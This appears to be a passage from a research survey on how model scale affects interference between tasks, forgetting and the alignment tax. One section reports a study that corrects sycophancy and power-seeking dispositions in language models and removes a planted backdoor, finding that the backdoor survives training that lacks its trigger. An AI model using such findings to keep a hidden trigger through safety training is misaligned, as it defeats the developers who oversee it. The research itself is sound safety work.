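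More training tokens also reduced the penalty. This seems to conflict with the finding that Spanish suffered more interference when a model of fixed size had more Spanish data. But here the one-language model spent all its tokens on one language, and the joint model had to divide the same number among many. Part of the penalty was therefore a shortage of practice, which more tokens relieve. To separate the two shortages, Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula

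L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of languages, D is now the number of tokens per language, and L∞ is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The estimated values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. With model size and data per language fixed, quadrupling the number of languages raises the parameter term by about 16%, because more languages share the parameters. It lowers the data term by about 5%, because training on each language also helps a little with the others.

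A developer who wants four times as many languages without losing quality needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises to about 3.8 times the original. Four separate models would need four times the parameters and computation. Languages therefore compete for parameters, but each added language requires far fewer extra parameters than a separate model would.

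Languages also differ in ways the averages don't show. Longpre and colleagues measured how many tokens a 2-billion-parameter model needs to reach a given loss on one language when half its training data is in another. They scored a language pair zero if the model needs exactly twice as many tokens as a model trained on one language, and negative if it needs more. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Training on one language could also help a model learn another without the reverse being true.

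### Text, images and sound in 2026

In 2026, developers often build multimodal models as mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained models of this kind with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and sound. They found that the models did not use separate experts for each modality, though we might expect such a separation to reduce interference.

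Their formula treats a shared model as if it were a smaller model devoted to one modality. If a modality makes up a share h of the training tokens, its effective number of parameters is

N_eff = N · exp(c(1 − h))

The fitted value of c is −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for sound. The part of the loss that depends on size is A/N_eff^α, where α is 0.34, 0.50 and 0.32 respectively. If a modality makes up 10% of the tokens, the formula gives these results:

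| Modality | Effective parameters | Rise in the size-dependent loss | Increase in model size needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% of N | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Images | 47% of N | 47% | 2.1 times |
| Sound | 19% of N | 71% | 5.4 times |

None of these percentages depends on N. With ten times the parameters, the absolute penalty for sound falls by about half, but only because the size-dependent loss falls by half. This matches the constant proportional loss in the earlier example with square-root qualities. However, Khandelwal and colleagues assumed the constant percentage when they chose the form of N_eff, so the fit does not show that sharing reduces a model's effective parameter count by the same fraction at every size.

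Their formula includes a second kind of interference, in which tokens from one modality change how much the model learns from each token of another. Adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels out the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. More text can make up for this loss, but under the formula a larger model cannot reduce it, because this interference does not depend on the number of parameters.

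This interference depended on what the model had to do with the images. Text reduced the benefit of image data when the model had to produce images, but increased it when the model had to describe them. A general shortage of capacity does not easily explain this difference, since the same text takes up the same parameters in both cases. Images interfered strongly with sound, but sound had almost no reliable effect on text or images.

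The 2023 and 2026 formulas give different predictions for very large models. For text and images, Khandelwal and colleagues' fitted penalties approach zero but never become a benefit, whereas a positive S in the other formula guarantees a benefit at some scale. The two studies' models differ in design and in how they turn images into tokens, and these choices affect the fitted coefficients. Khandelwal and colleagues' formula predicted the losses of a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters, quite accurately, but this does not show whether the penalty would change sign at a hundred times that size.

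The synergy may also depend on how much of the data comes in matched pairs, such as a picture with its caption. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, point out that earlier formulas omit this. In one of their experiments, a network received an image of a written digit and a recording of a spoken one, and had to output the last digit of their sum. Neither input is useful alone. The network's accuracy stayed at chance until it had trained on enough matched pairs, and unmatched examples never helped with this task. Ma and Narayanan kept model size fixed in their main experiments, so they did not test whether scale reduces interference. But their results suggest that a model of any size might fail to benefit from a second modality because its data lacks pairs.

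### A case where width does not help

The clearest counterexample involves tasks that look very similar. In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, Li, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied graph neural networks, which learn about each member of a network partly from its neighbours. Each task was to predict whether a member of a social network, such as YouTube's, belonged to a particular community, so a hundred communities gave a hundred tasks.

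Training on a second community sometimes improved performance on the first and sometimes worsened it. Li and colleagues picked a pair of tasks that interfered and trained networks of increasing width on both tasks together and on the first task alone. They measured performance on the first task by its F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of a community's members without including many outsiders.

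| Width | F1, trained jointly | F1, trained separately | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24.8 | 46.3 | 21.5 |
| 64 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 20.8 |
| 128 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 10.9 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 42.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,024 | 26.5 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
| 2,048 | 19.7 | 43.6 | 23.9 |

The gap halved by a width of 256, but then grew until it was larger than at the start. A shortage of units cannot explain the gap at the greatest width. A network with 1,024 units per layer scored 43.3 on its own, and a network with 2,048 has roughly enough room for two separate networks of that size, but joint training did not find such a solution.

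The separate scores suggest why this case differs from translation. They did not improve with width, so even the narrowest network was already large enough for the task, and the shadow price of capacity was close to zero. In translation, the small models had millions of examples but too few parameters to use them well. Here each task had only a small number of labelled members, and the wider networks had far more parameters than those examples could determine.

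Li and colleagues attribute the interference to differences in community structure. A graph network spreads information along links, and communities in different parts of the network need different patterns of spreading. They computed these patterns for all the tasks. On the YouTube data, the patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.248 for tasks that their method grouped together and 0.022 for tasks in different groups. This fits their explanation, although it doesn't prove that the difference in patterns causes the interference.

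The experiment shows that a large gap between joint and separate training can remain after a 64-fold increase in model width. It does not show how common such cases are, because the pair of tasks was chosen for its interference.

### When the old task leaves training

When a developer drops a task from training, later steps no longer repair the damage to it. Researchers call the resulting loss forgetting.

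In one multimodal experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues took a model with 8.3 billion parameters, trained only on text, and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, of which only 10 billion were text. Its loss on text jumped and did not settle, which their formula failed to predict. When 40 billion of the 50 billion tokens were text, the loss did settle. Both runs used the same model, so its size cannot explain the difference.

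Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, designed experiments to separate two possible causes of forgetting, a shortage of capacity and the lack of a training signal. They took small language models and trained them further on Spanish. To protect what a model already knew, they had it generate text before the new training, then penalized the KL divergence between its old and new predictions on that text as it trained. Training on old material like this is called replay.

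One model, trained on 20 tokens per parameter before the Spanish training, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, with 6 million parameters, was first trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter. With a weak penalty it learned Spanish but forgot English. With a strong penalty it kept its English but learned less Spanish, and no setting achieved both. This passes the test for a capacity shortage in the model, because a model with spare capacity did not have this tradeoff.

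But a model can also forget when it has enough parameters for all its tasks. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with a remainder. Without replay, it completely lost its earlier skills each time it learned a new one. It kept all four with replay, which shows that it had enough parameters for them. The forgetting came from drift, as with the solved task in the two-parameter example.

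Model size had a smaller effect than replay. Among models that had reached the same loss before the new training, larger ones forgot less, both with and without replay, but replay removed most of the forgetting at every size. These comparisons favor larger models in a way that may not hold in practice. A larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the larger models had much more spare capacity when the new training began. Developers who want models that are cheap to run often keep training small ones far beyond that point, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter according to Marek and colleagues.

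The type of replay matters for qualities that are hard to measure. Unlike gradient surgery, replay with a model's own samples needs no loss function for the neglected quality, because it keeps the model's predictions as they were. In principle, it could protect the readability of a model's programs even if nobody can score readability, as long as the samples include enough programs. It cannot improve a quality, though.

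*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports a larger effect of model size. Small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more of it, which the paper attributes to their greater capacity. Yet including just 1% of pretraining data in the new training reduced forgetting. If the models had had no spare capacity, this would probably have helped only by making them learn less of the new material.

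### Why studies of forgetting disagree

*RL's Razor* (2025) cites two older, often-cited studies, one by Ramasesh and others and one by Luo and others, as evidence that forgetting diminishes as models grow. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) instead summarizes the study by Luo and others as finding that forgetting gets worse with scale, with a drop of about 10% on a test of general knowledge. The second summary is more specific, and if it is right, the findings of the two older studies conflict.

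The choice of measure alone can produce such a disagreement. Suppose that a small model's score on a four-choice test falls from 40% to 35%, and a large model's falls from 65% to 55%. The large model has lost twice as many points. But guessing would score 25%, and the small model has lost a third of its score above that level, while the large model has lost a quarter. A researcher could therefore report either that interference grows with scale or that it shrinks.

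More recent measurements on finished models show little effect of size on interference. *RL's Razor* trained Qwen 2.5 language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on example answers to science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size. High accuracy on the science questions came with a substantial fall in scores on earlier tests.

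*CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models from several families on a wide range of abilities and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Larger models retained some abilities better but not others, depending on the training method. The clearest exception was citation handling, which worsened more in small models. *CapTrack* attributes forgetting mainly to the combination of training objective, data and ability. But it grouped models from different families together, so differences between families could hide a modest effect of size.

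These results are compatible with those of Marek and colleagues if most forgetting in finished models comes from drift. Extra parameters help a model that is full, but they do much less for one that has room but gets no signal to preserve its old abilities. Marek and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate, which means smaller steps, reduced forgetting. A comparison between sizes can therefore mislead if the training settings suit one size better than another.

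The strongest evidence that size removes interference comes from joint training, where every task still counts towards the loss. An unrewarded task does not, so the most relevant experiments are those without replay, and they give the weakest support for a benefit from scale.

| Study | Sizes | Comparison | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | 11 million to 705 million parameters | Joint or separate training on language pairs | Interference turns into synergy |
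| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 8 million to 30 billion parameters | Joint or separate training on two modalities | Competition shrinks; speech and text cross the barrier |
| Longpre and colleagues | 10 million to 8 billion parameters | Many languages or one | Penalty shrinks |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 457 million to 12.6 billion parameters | Fitted losses with and without other modalities | Penalty from sharing parameters shrinks; interference through the data does not |
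| Li and colleagues | 32 to 2,048 units wide | Joint or separate training on a pair of graph tasks that interfere | Large gap remains |
| Marek and colleagues | Small models, matched by loss before new training | Old task before and after new training | Less forgetting, but replay matters more |
| *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* | Several sizes of language model | Pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning | Less forgetting |
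| *RL's Razor* | 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters | Accuracy on new task against accuracy on old tests | No change in the trade-off |
| *CapTrack* | Small, medium and large groups | Many abilities before and after further training | No consistent direction |

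## The part of the alignment tax that scale can remove

In safety training, developers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests or giving honest answers, but the model may get worse at mathematics or programming as a side effect. This loss of capability is called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general benchmarks before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a negative tax means the model improved.

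A difference in scores shows how large the tax is, but not what caused it. If a model lost programming skill because it had too few dimensions to keep programming separate from safety, a wider model should lose less. If programming and safety are related at any width, adding dimensions won't reduce the loss.

### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric theory that separates these two causes. It describes one layer of a model, which represents each input as a list of d numbers. Safety is a direction v in this space. Each capability i has a direction cᵢ, along which a small change would improve that capability fastest. All these vectors have length 1. If training shifts the model's representations by δ, then

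change in safety = v · δ

change in capability i = cᵢ · δ

The shift can't be longer than a budget B. Young derives this limit from the usual penalty on KL divergence, which is roughly proportional to the square of the shift's length when the shift is small.

With a single capability, let ρ = v · c be its overlap with safety. Suppose the developer accepts a change of ΔC in the capability. That fixes the part of the shift that lies along c. The rest of the shift is at right angles to c and has a length of at most √(B² − ΔC²), and only a fraction √(1 − ρ²) of that length can count towards safety. The largest possible safety gain is therefore

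ΔS = ρ·ΔC + √(1 − ρ²) · √(B² − ΔC²)

This is the trade-off frontier. For example, suppose B = 1 and ρ = −0.6. Training that ignores the capability moves straight along v, gaining 1 unit of safety and losing 0.6 units of capability. Training that holds the capability constant gains 0.8 units of safety. If the developer accepts a capability loss of 0.3, half the loss from ignoring it, the safety gain rises to 0.94, which recovers most of the 0.2 units given up by holding the capability constant.

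With several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of v's projection onto the subspace that the capability directions span. For one capability this is ρ², or 0.36 in the example. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is

B·√(1 − τ)

Squaring removes the sign of the overlap, so τ does not show whether safety and capability conflict. With ρ = +0.6 the tax rate is still 0.36, but moving straight along v now raises the capability by 0.6. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but with ρ = 1 the frontier formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so both rise together. The tax rate is thus like the absolute value of the teacher's C₁₂. It measures how much safety a developer gives up by holding every capability constant, and there would be no point in holding them constant if they were going to improve.

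### The two parts of the tax rate

Young splits the overlap between safety and each capability into two parts:

v · cᵢ = γᵢ + εᵢ

The intrinsic overlap γᵢ is the overlap that would remain in an infinitely wide model. Advanced chemistry may have intrinsic overlap because much of the same knowledge applies to both useful and dangerous compounds. The packing residual εᵢ is the extra overlap that superposition causes in a model of finite width.

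If the capability directions are nearly at right angles to one another, τ is about equal to the sum of the squared overlaps. The related capabilities contribute τ₀, the sum of the γᵢ². Each of the m′ unrelated capabilities has no intrinsic overlap, and if its direction is random, its squared overlap with safety averages 1/d. Adding these up gives

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

Suppose a model with 2,000 dimensions has 200 capabilities unrelated to safety and one related capability whose overlap with safety is 0.2, so that τ₀ = 0.04.

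| Dimensions d | Unrelated capabilities m′ | Packing term m′/d | Tax rate τ | Safety gain at no capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.93B |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97B |
| 20,000 | 632 (growing as √d) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.96B |
| 20,000 | 2,000 (growing as d) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.93B |

The packing term meets the test for a shortage in the model because adding dimensions removes it. The irreducible part τ₀ does not, because it remains when dimensions are added, just as extra parameters did not reduce the overlap in the two-parameter example.

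The number of parameters in a transformer, the usual design for language models, grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, a model ten times as wide has about a thousand times as many parameters. The packing term therefore shrinks slowly as the number of parameters grows.

Whether the packing term shrinks with width depends on m′. A fixed set of benchmarks keeps m′ constant, so the tax measured on it should fall as width grows. But larger models also learn to do more things. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to width, a developer who tests only the original 200 would measure a shrinking packing term even though the term for all the model's abilities stayed the same.

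Each unrelated ability would still be affected less in the wider model. A shift of length B along v typically changes such an ability by about B/√d, which is 0.022B at 2,000 dimensions and 0.007B at 20,000. If the directions are random, the change is as likely to improve the ability as to harm it.

The formula can also cover only a limited number of abilities. Features outnumber dimensions in superposition, so if every feature counted as a capability, the capability directions would normally span the whole space. The tax rate would then be 1 at any width, and no safety gain would come without a loss of capability. So m′ can include only the unrelated abilities that a developer insists on keeping exactly as they were.

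### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions, that unrelated directions are random, and that training makes only small changes. Young acknowledges that real models learn structured representations. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, for instance, common features overlapped less than rare ones, so the tax on common skills could be lower than m′/d suggests.

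Long training could make the tax higher than the theory predicts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless material such as mathematics problems damages a model's safety. The gradients may start almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety, but curvature bends the path of training towards them. If safety training affects capabilities in the same way, a developer who measures the overlap beforehand will underestimate how much capability the model loses.

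Young reports no new experiments. Several earlier findings fit the theory. For example, a method that keeps safety training away from capability directions lowers most benchmark scores by less than 1%. Young does not count these findings as evidence, because they would fit any theory that allows a continuous range between full conflict and independence. Young proposes future work to measure the tax on each task in models of increasing width. If the tax on a task keeps falling, the task's overlap with safety comes from packing, but if it levels off above zero, some of the overlap is intrinsic.

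### Early measurements by model size

The first measurements suggested that the alignment tax is small or absent in large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each task, the models were given 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words in all, showing how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves. On two sets of programming problems, smaller models did much worse with these conversations than without them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with them.

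On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations in the prompt imposed a small tax that did not clearly depend on model size. By Young's test, this tax would be intrinsic, while the one on programming would be reducible. But reading a prompt changes none of a model's parameters, and Askell and colleagues suspect that the prompt confused the smaller models. They also trained models to behave as if the prompt were present, and the Lambada tax was again small. They warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

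*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested one such method, which bases the reward on people's preferences between answers. After training, smaller models did worse on a wide variety of evaluations. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tasks given without examples and about the same when the prompt included some. The improvement may therefore come from following instructions better rather than from new knowledge. In either case, a packing residual can't explain the improvement, because extra width should bring the average effect of random overlaps towards zero rather than turn a loss into a gain.

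The alignment tax depends on the amount of training as well as the size of the model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax rose as reinforcement learning pushed the reward higher. In Young's theory, this corresponds to using a larger budget B. The taxes on two models of different sizes are therefore comparable only if training has moved the models equally far or made them equally safe.

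Recent models show large differences that size does not explain. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared accuracy in 101 languages before and after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. For the largest model it tested in each family, the average losses were:

| Model | Parameters | Loss in percentage points |
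|---|---|---|
| TinyAya | 3.35 billion | 2.07 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 4.71 |
| Qwen 3 | 30 billion | 2.23 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 9.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 1.02 |

Gemma 4 lost more than four times as much as TinyAya, which is about a ninth of its size. These families differ in data, design and training, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from scale within a family, but it shows that such a benefit can be small compared with the effects of developers' other choices. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found that overall scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters. It concluded that the post-training method mattered more than scale for how a model balances safety and usefulness.

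### Does width turn the tax into cooperation?

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, May 2026) argues that width plays a much larger role. Amin measured reasoning with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model chooses sensible continuations, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, so models that were better at reasoning were less truthful. When Amin divided both scores by each model's width, the correlation became +0.963. It also changed from negative to positive in the other four model families tested. Amin concluded that the apparent conflict arises because the output layer is too narrow for the several capabilities that share it.

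Dividing both scores by the same growing number can produce this result by itself. If every model scored exactly 30 on one test and 25 on another, the scores would have no relationship. Divided by width, however, both would fall together as models got wider, with a correlation of exactly +1. The same thing can happen even when the original scores conflict perfectly, as in these invented figures:

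| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 28 | 23.3 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 26 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 22 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 60 | 18 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Dividing both scores by width changes their correlation from −1 to +0.98. Width grows eightfold while neither score changes by more than a factor of two, so width mostly determines both ratios. The widest model in the table is the best at reasoning but has the lowest reasoning score after division. We should therefore expect positive correlations in the five families whether or not width reduces the conflict.

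Amin admits that a shared denominator can create a false correlation and points to a more direct measurement. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the similarity between representations of reasoning and truthfulness fell from 0.725 to 0.639 when they passed through the output layer. A wider output layer raised the similarity to 0.805. This measurement avoids the problem with ratios, but it doesn't show whether the model answers more questions correctly. In Young's theory, greater similarity would mean a higher tax rate unless the sign of the overlap made it a benefit.

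A simple shortage of width also doesn't explain the pattern across sizes. The model with 410 million parameters has narrower layers, yet its output layer increased the similarity instead of reducing it. Amin attributes this to the smaller model still keeping reasoning and truthfulness in separate directions, which its output layer can handle. If so, the problem at 1 billion parameters is a mismatch between the representations and the output layer, not just a lack of dimensions.

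In any case, the correlations don't measure the alignment tax, because they come from base models, which have had no alignment training. The negative correlation may also result largely from TruthfulQA itself, whose designers built it so that larger models would do worse. Amin found negative correlations only for pairs of tests that included TruthfulQA. Reasoning, common sense and general knowledge improved together at nearly every model size.

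### The effort needed to reach a safety target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asked how much safety training models of different sizes need to reach the same target. The October 2026 paper reports preregistered studies, for which Canale published the plan of analysis before looking at the results. It models the effort needed for a model with N parameters as

effort = a·N^α

The exponent α measures how fast the effort grows. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, pretraining computation grows in proportion to N, so safety training takes a shrinking share of the total when α is below 1. With α = 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation for safety training to reach the target, so the share falls to about 40% of what it was.

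Other researchers had trained Pythia models to classify messages as spam or not and to resist deliberately misleading inputs. Canale reanalyzed the public data on these models to calculate how much computation each one needed to limit attacks to a 10% success rate while losing no more than 2 points of accuracy on ordinary messages.

In a second study, Canale trained small adapters on top of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The goal was to correct false answers, risky dispositions such as seeking power, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has stated), and to remove a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only after a secret trigger.

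| Problem to correct | Models | Exponent | Interval, adjusted for multiple tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky dispositions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
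| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the backdoor's trigger was enough to remove the backdoor at every model size, but in four of the five models it survived training on 4,096 examples without the trigger. Canale repeated the work on false answers and risky dispositions with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and reached the same conclusions, although the one on dispositions depended on the smallest model.

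The result for false answers depends heavily on the models' starting error rates. Before the correction, 53% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's answers were false, compared with 12% of the largest model's, which was already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (both measured without the usual confirmation at a second checkpoint), and the verdict became undetermined. The same change made little difference for risky dispositions, which were not initially rarer in larger models.

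The advantage of scale also came mostly from the smaller models. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky dispositions, and near 72 billion the effort may have been growing as fast as model size. In the Pythia study, smaller classifiers trained for more rounds than larger ones, which probably inflated the compute they used and lowered the exponent.

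Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. Each test question had only two possible answers, so some of the training may have taught the models the format. An exponent is specific to a training method as well as to a risk. A toy model in the same paper assumes that corrections use up capability, but neither study tests this.

These exponents therefore measure the effort of making a model safer, not the alignment tax. A model that needs little training could still lose a valuable skill. The Qwen2.5 study does include one indirect measure of the tax, because a model met its target only if its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than 2 points. In the runs for which Canale plots these scores, only the 0.5-billion-parameter model lost capability during the correction. It met the target in one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions.

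This agrees with the early finding that small models lose the most capability, but it does not show that they lacked dimensions. Training stopped soon after a model reached its target, and larger models usually needed fewer examples to reach it. The larger models may have kept their capabilities because training changed them less. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train models of several widths until each had changed by the same amount, then compare how much capability each lost on each task, including tasks unrelated to safety.

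## How much capacity reinforcement learning uses, and why domains still interfere

Limited capacity can link a rewarded task to an unrewarded one only if capacity is scarce during the rewarded training. Capacity is probably scarce in pretraining, where the data far exceeds what a model can store. Later training stages add much less information, and several attempts to measure the amount have produced very small estimates. Yet developers of large models report that training in one domain can worsen performance in another, so this interference may need a different explanation.

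### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information a developer must add to a pretrained model before it does a task well. For a model with parameters θ, they define the complexity of task T at performance δ as

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

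This C is a length in bits, unrelated to the teacher's effort cost. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. The model and standard software libraries do not count towards the program's length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of all three kinds and kept the best.

| Model | Task | Score before | Score after | Program length |
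|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B | School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Below 30% | 72.2% | 0.5 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 32B | The same problems | Below 30% | 78.4% | 151 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | English to French translation (BLEU score) | 22.6 | 34.4 | 0.5 kilobytes |

At the 3.6 bits per parameter found in the memorization experiments, 151 kilobytes would fill about 340,000 parameters, or 0.001% of the 32-billion-parameter model.

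Gaining the last few points can require a far larger program. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of a complete copy of the model. Olmo3 7B needed only about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score. All these figures are upper bounds, and the 6.2 gigabytes may reflect the search more than the task. For post-trained versions of the two models, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, although their post-training had included material from the same tests.

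A short program can have large side effects. An instruction to answer only in French takes a few bytes but spoils almost every task that calls for English. Task complexity therefore measures how much storage a new skill needs, but not its interference with other skills.

### How many bits a reward carries

There is a reason to expect especially small numbers from reinforcement learning, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) sets out. In policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, the model attempts a problem and receives one reward at the end. The update from one attempt is

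G = A · ∇log π(τ)

Here τ is the text the model wrote, π(τ) is the probability it gave to that text, and A, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward for that problem. The gradient of log π(τ) depends only on the model and its own text, so the update can carry information about what the developer rewards only through A. If A can take B values, it carries at most log₂B bits, which is one bit when the reward is pass or fail. Fine-tuning on example answers supplies about one bit per token, so an example thousands of tokens long can supply thousands of bits.

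In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. Training the smallest standard adapter for this model (a rank-1 LoRA), which has 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion. When the models were fine-tuned on examples instead, small adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, and smaller adapters fell behind sooner. A shortage of capacity should produce this pattern, which did not appear in reinforcement learning.

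Even larger training runs use little capacity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million attempts. If it learned one bit from each attempt and stored 3.6 bits per parameter, everything it learned from rewards would fit into 1.5 million parameters. Filling even a 1-billion-parameter model would take 3.6 billion attempts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage per token of pretraining data, assuming about 30 bits per parameter. That is close to what it would need to learn everything in the training signal. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would have had only a third of a bit per token.

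An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could exceed the one-bit limit. With only a pass-or-fail reward, an attempt yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 95% success rate, each attempt yields about 0.29 bits, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

The argument has a more serious limit when applied to interference, because it measures how much information the model learns and not how much its parameters change. Each update changes the probability of the whole text, including the parts that had nothing to do with success. Over many attempts, the changes to irrelevant parts should mostly cancel out, but changes to anything that tends to accompany success will not, whether or not it contributed. A change that carries very few bits of information can also do damage. In the two-parameter example, adjusting a single number undid a task that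 the model had already solved.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that still works. The size of an ordinary adapter depends on the width of the model, so they designed one that does not:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

W is a matrix of the model's weights, and U, Σ and V describe its strongest directions. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share.

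Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters, stored in 26 bytes, raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Fine-tuning on example answers reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Across six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, training 196 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the average score from 40.3 to 53.2, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full training's result.

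Part of the 15-point gain could come from learning to format answers as the scorer expects, since the same untrained model scores 76% on GSM8K in one of the paper's set-ups and 88.2% in another. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

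Each of the thirteen trained parameters controls a fixed pattern of change across whole weight matrices, so adjusting one shifts nearly every weight in them. The update takes almost no storage, but it can alter how the model responds to any input.

### Which weights change

Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every parameter, but it seems to leave most of them unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters had not changed. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged. This might suggest that most of the network is free for other tasks.

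Many weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning because of rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away a single update unless it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a count designed for this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed too. An unchanged weight is therefore often one that moved too little to register, and it may still be important for another task.

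The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's parameters unchanged. The other 14% of the 671-billion-parameter model is about 94 billion weights, which changed in response to at most 5.3 million bits of reward.

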